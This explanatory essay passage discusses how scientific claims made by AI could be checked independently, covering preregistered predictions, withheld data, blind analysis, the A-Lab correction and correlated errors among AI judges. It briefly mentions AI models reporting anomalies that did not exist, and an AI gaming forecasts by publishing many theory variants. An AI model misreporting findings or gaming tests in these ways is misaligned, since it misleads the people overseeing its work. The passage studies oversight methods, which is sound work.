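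Training an AI to produce deep theories faces a related problem, because testing such a theory can take decades or centuries and early evidence can be misleading. AI improved quickly at programming and mathematics partly because a computer can check an answer at once, and some people expect the same in science because experiments can check theories. But in 1543 Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's, and it needed extra small circles because he refused to use Ptolemy's off-centre point of constant motion. Rewarding an AI for fitting the data of that time would not have favoured Copernicus's system. Likewise, nobody could tell beforehand that an unseen planet would explain Uranus's motion but not Mercury's. If this argument is right, science needs people, or AI systems, that each pursue a different idea stubbornly for years.

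The argument is convincing about recognising a good theory, but weaker about exposing a false one. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before Bessel measured stellar parallax in 1838. Wien's law was refuted within weeks once Rubens and Kurlbaum could measure radiation at 51 µm. Most of the long delays were waits for equipment or for a better idea, and AI could shorten both. *Nature*'s *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. But AI could not speed up the events themselves. For example, observing one full cycle of the variation Laplace found in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn takes nearly 900 years.

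## How could a check stay independent if AI does part of the work?

If an AI collects or analyses the data used to test its own theory, its mistakes about the theory can affect the result. Human scientists have the same problem and have developed ways to keep their expectations out of their results. Most of these would also work on an AI, as long as it cannot access the information people are hiding from it.

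### Predictions published in advance

Anyone who has seen a result can adjust a theory to fit it, so scientists give more credit to a prediction published before the measurement. Einstein published his final value for the bending of starlight in 1915, more than three years before the eclipse expeditions tested it.

AI systems have already done well at predicting events that they cannot have memorised. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast questions such as whether an American state would restrict the building of data centres. But the contest doesn't test explanations, and an AI can forecast well even if its explanation is bad.

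Publishing predictions in advance gives little protection if the AI can publish any number of them. Suppose five experiments each have two possible results, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An AI that publishes 32 versions of a theory, one for each combination, is certain to have one that gets all five right. That version would impress only people who had not heard of the other 31. A public register of every prediction, including the failures, would prevent this. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason.

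An AI may predict, even by accident, only what its theory gets right. A register of its predictions does not help in that case, so people still need to choose the test conditions themselves.

### Data withheld from the AI

People can test a theory on existing data if the AI has never seen them. Hindustan Times describes how companies give their forecasting systems snapshots of old information and have them predict events that have since happened, so the companies don't have to wait for the outcome. In principle, a developer could train an AI only on physics published before 1900 and ask it how strongly a hot body radiates at 51 µm.

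It is hard to be sure that an AI has not already seen the answers to the questions it is tested on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some forecasts were so close to certainty that the models had probably seen the answers in training, so the study repeated its analysis on the 414 questions that appeared unaffected.

A dispute in mathematics shows how hard it can be to settle such a question afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who worked for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on the same problem and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster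 asked whether those drafts could have contributed to OpenAI's solution, but stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI said that no person or AI at the company had seen the work. At first it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that anonymised data from its products had helped improve its models. Days later it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Outsiders have no obvious way to check these claims.

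Withheld data also lose value with repeated use. If each false theory has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test by luck, and the AI learns each time whether its latest theory has passed, the chance that at least one false theory passes within 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The safest data are those that experimenters collected after the AI's training ended, stored where the AI could not reach them, and used only once.

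### Blind analysis and hidden signals

In blind analysis, scientists hide the result from whoever is working it out. In the early 1930s the American physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus whose result depended on an angle of about 340°. He asked his machinist to choose the exact angle and not to tell him. Dunnington measured the angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis, which kept him from ending his search for errors as soon as he got the value he expected. Fermilab's muon team hid the rate of its clock for the same reason.

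Suppose a theory predicts 100, and an outsider adds a secret number between −10 and 10 to the data. The analyst sees 107. The true reading could be anything from 97 to 117, so the analyst cannot tell whether a proposed correction of −2 would move the result toward the theory or away from it. This method works as well on an AI as on a person, as long as the AI never learns the number. It does not detect or correct faults in the instrument or the theoretical prediction.

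Physicists also hide false signals in real data to test whether their analysis would detect true ones. In September 2010 the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO and Virgo recorded what looked like two very dense bodies spiralling together. The scientists analysed the event for six months and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that a few colleagues had created the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. The team had also noticed an earlier hidden signal, from 2007, but had not thought it strong enough to claim as a discovery.

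These exercises tested the whole chain from detector to publication, including the scientists' judgement. But the hidden signal had the shape that general relativity predicts, so finding it did not show that the team would have noticed a wave of another shape. People who test an AI analyst this way would need to hide some signals that its theory does not allow, and also give it some data with no signal. The simulated room with ordinary physics was a test with no signal, and several AI models reported anomalies there that did not exist.

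### Open data and the A-Lab

If a laboratory publishes its raw data, outsiders can repeat the analysis without trusting whoever did it first. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley in California, was an early test of this with AI. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, described how the lab used computer calculations, earlier publications and machine learning to plan experiments and interpret the results, while robots mixed and heated the powders. The original abstract, listed on the literature site QxMD, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

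To identify a product, the A-Lab passed X-rays through the powder and compared the resulting peaks with those calculated for the predicted crystal. Chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. The chemists thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce nearly the same peaks, apart from some weak extra ones. The automated analysis started from the predicted structure, so it was prone to the same problem as a microscope program with a template.

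The A-Lab team later reanalysed the patterns by hand. In Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, they acknowledged the concerns about whether the structures were correctly identified and whether they were new. According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary of that notice, the new analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four undecided. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

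The correction supports the A-Lab's claim to have made most of its targets, which critics had disputed, but not the claim that attracted attention. Both sides could argue about particular peaks because the diffraction patterns were public. Open data would not have helped if the system had recorded only the readings that supported its conclusions, so it matters who decides which readings to keep.

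The critics examined a few dozen materials, but AI can propose far more. Google DeepMind predicted over two million crystal structures and considered about 380,000 promising enough to make. La Opinión reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample and found no truly novel compound, since many were adaptations of known materials. DeepMind replied that it had checked every structure for novelty, and that many useful materials differ from known ones by a single substituted atom. Random sampling suits this kind of check because the sample size needed for a given accuracy hardly depends on the number of predictions.

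### A second AI as checker

People who cannot follow an AI's work could ask another AI to check it. This helps only if the second AI does not make the same mistakes, and two large studies in 2025 found that different language models often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. In another set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

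Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. A common one is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to distinguish different wrong answers and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those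 models were. Goel and colleagues caution that they found correlations, not causes, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

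n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
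| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from three companies, but together they provide little more evidence than one independent judge would. Differences in question difficulty did not explain this lack of independence, and one common training method did not reproduce it in smaller models. Adding weaker models provides more independent evidence but makes the majority vote slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

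Other tests give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Knowing which companies made two models is also a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen.

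There is also evidence for using a second model. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different companies solve each problem separately and chose the answer that most of them gave. This worked better than asking one model many times. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.47) than between repeated attempts by the same model (0.68). But on six of 198 graduate-level science questions, all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of those were marking errors. In one of the others, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions, where the answer key had 3,536.

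In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the improvement may have come from that model being a stronger reviewer.

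A second AI is more useful for finding faults than for giving approval. People can often check for themselves whether a step it flags is wrong, but its approval is weaker evidence because it may share the first AI's mistakes. With even a 10% chance of a shared error, no number of approvals can count for much. The checker may not need to be as capable as the AI it checks. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a small open model found the errors in 137 of 140 faulty proofs when researchers gave it 12 varied instructions for checking them. Another small model found only 90 with the same instructions, and either might do worse on proofs that people cannot follow.

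### What a formal proof certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A separate, fairly small program does the checking, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If an AI claimed that its theory implied a certain number, a formal proof could remove the need to trust the AI's derivation.

The proof would show only that the number follows from the premises. Kelvin's 1862 formula for the age of the Earth follows from his premises, and Lean could verify that. But the proof would have to state as a premise that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, which is the assumption Perry later questioned. A formal proof could therefore help people find the assumptions in an AI's theory, if there are few enough to read.

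*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method cannot be applied broadly to science because scientists have no agreed set of axioms. Quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity, for example, are inconsistent with each other, and any statement can be derived from contradictory premises. The paper describes AI-Descartes, a system that finds formulas in data and then uses a theorem prover to test them against known theory. This test can eliminate formulas that fit by luck, but it would also have counted against Planck's radiation formula in October 1900, because the formula did not follow from the physics of the time.

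Somebody also has to translate the scientific claim into the formal language, and the proof assistant cannot check whether the translation is faithful. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pound-force units and another read them as newtons, a mistake that could happen even if each program's arithmetic was perfect. Comparing two translations helps only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on programming tasks that AI models had translated into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they agreed 25% of the time in one set of tasks and 10% in another. Using two different languages reduced these figures to 22% and 6%.

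### Teaching people what the AI knows

People would depend less on all these methods if they could learn the AI's theory themselves. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. According to a 72news.ru summary of an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, Kim selected ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had used these ideas. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the program's reasoning.

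Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Kim herself says that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with a way of solving problems that they couldn't explain to colleagues. A chess player can also test an idea by playing a game, while a scientist who has learned a false theory well will still give wrong answers.

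Physicists have understood some AI-generated solutions but not others. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that an AI used by Krenn's team designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should in theory be more sensitive than existing plans. The physicists could calculate the designs' performance by hand and with independent software, but after half a year they still did not understand the overall idea. They had more success with Theseus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as simple graphs and removes every unnecessary part. They understood one of its solutions at once and extended it to more complex cases.

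Krenn and Champion adopt a standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. People also need this ability in order to guess where a theory might fail. Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, answer questions and set exercises. The exercises would test whether a student had grasped the theory, not whether it was true, and a Teacher AI that shared the discoverer's mistakes would pass them on.

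The Noahpinion post *A conversation with Claude* doubts that some discoveries can be taught at all. Human science looks for patterns that fit into a short formula, but nature may also contain useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Krenn is more hopeful and thinks tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break an incomprehensible solution into pieces people can manage.

People may be able to check a theory without fully understanding it. Perry could not calculate how heat moves in a partly fluid Earth, but he understood Kelvin's model well enough to know which assumption to doubt.
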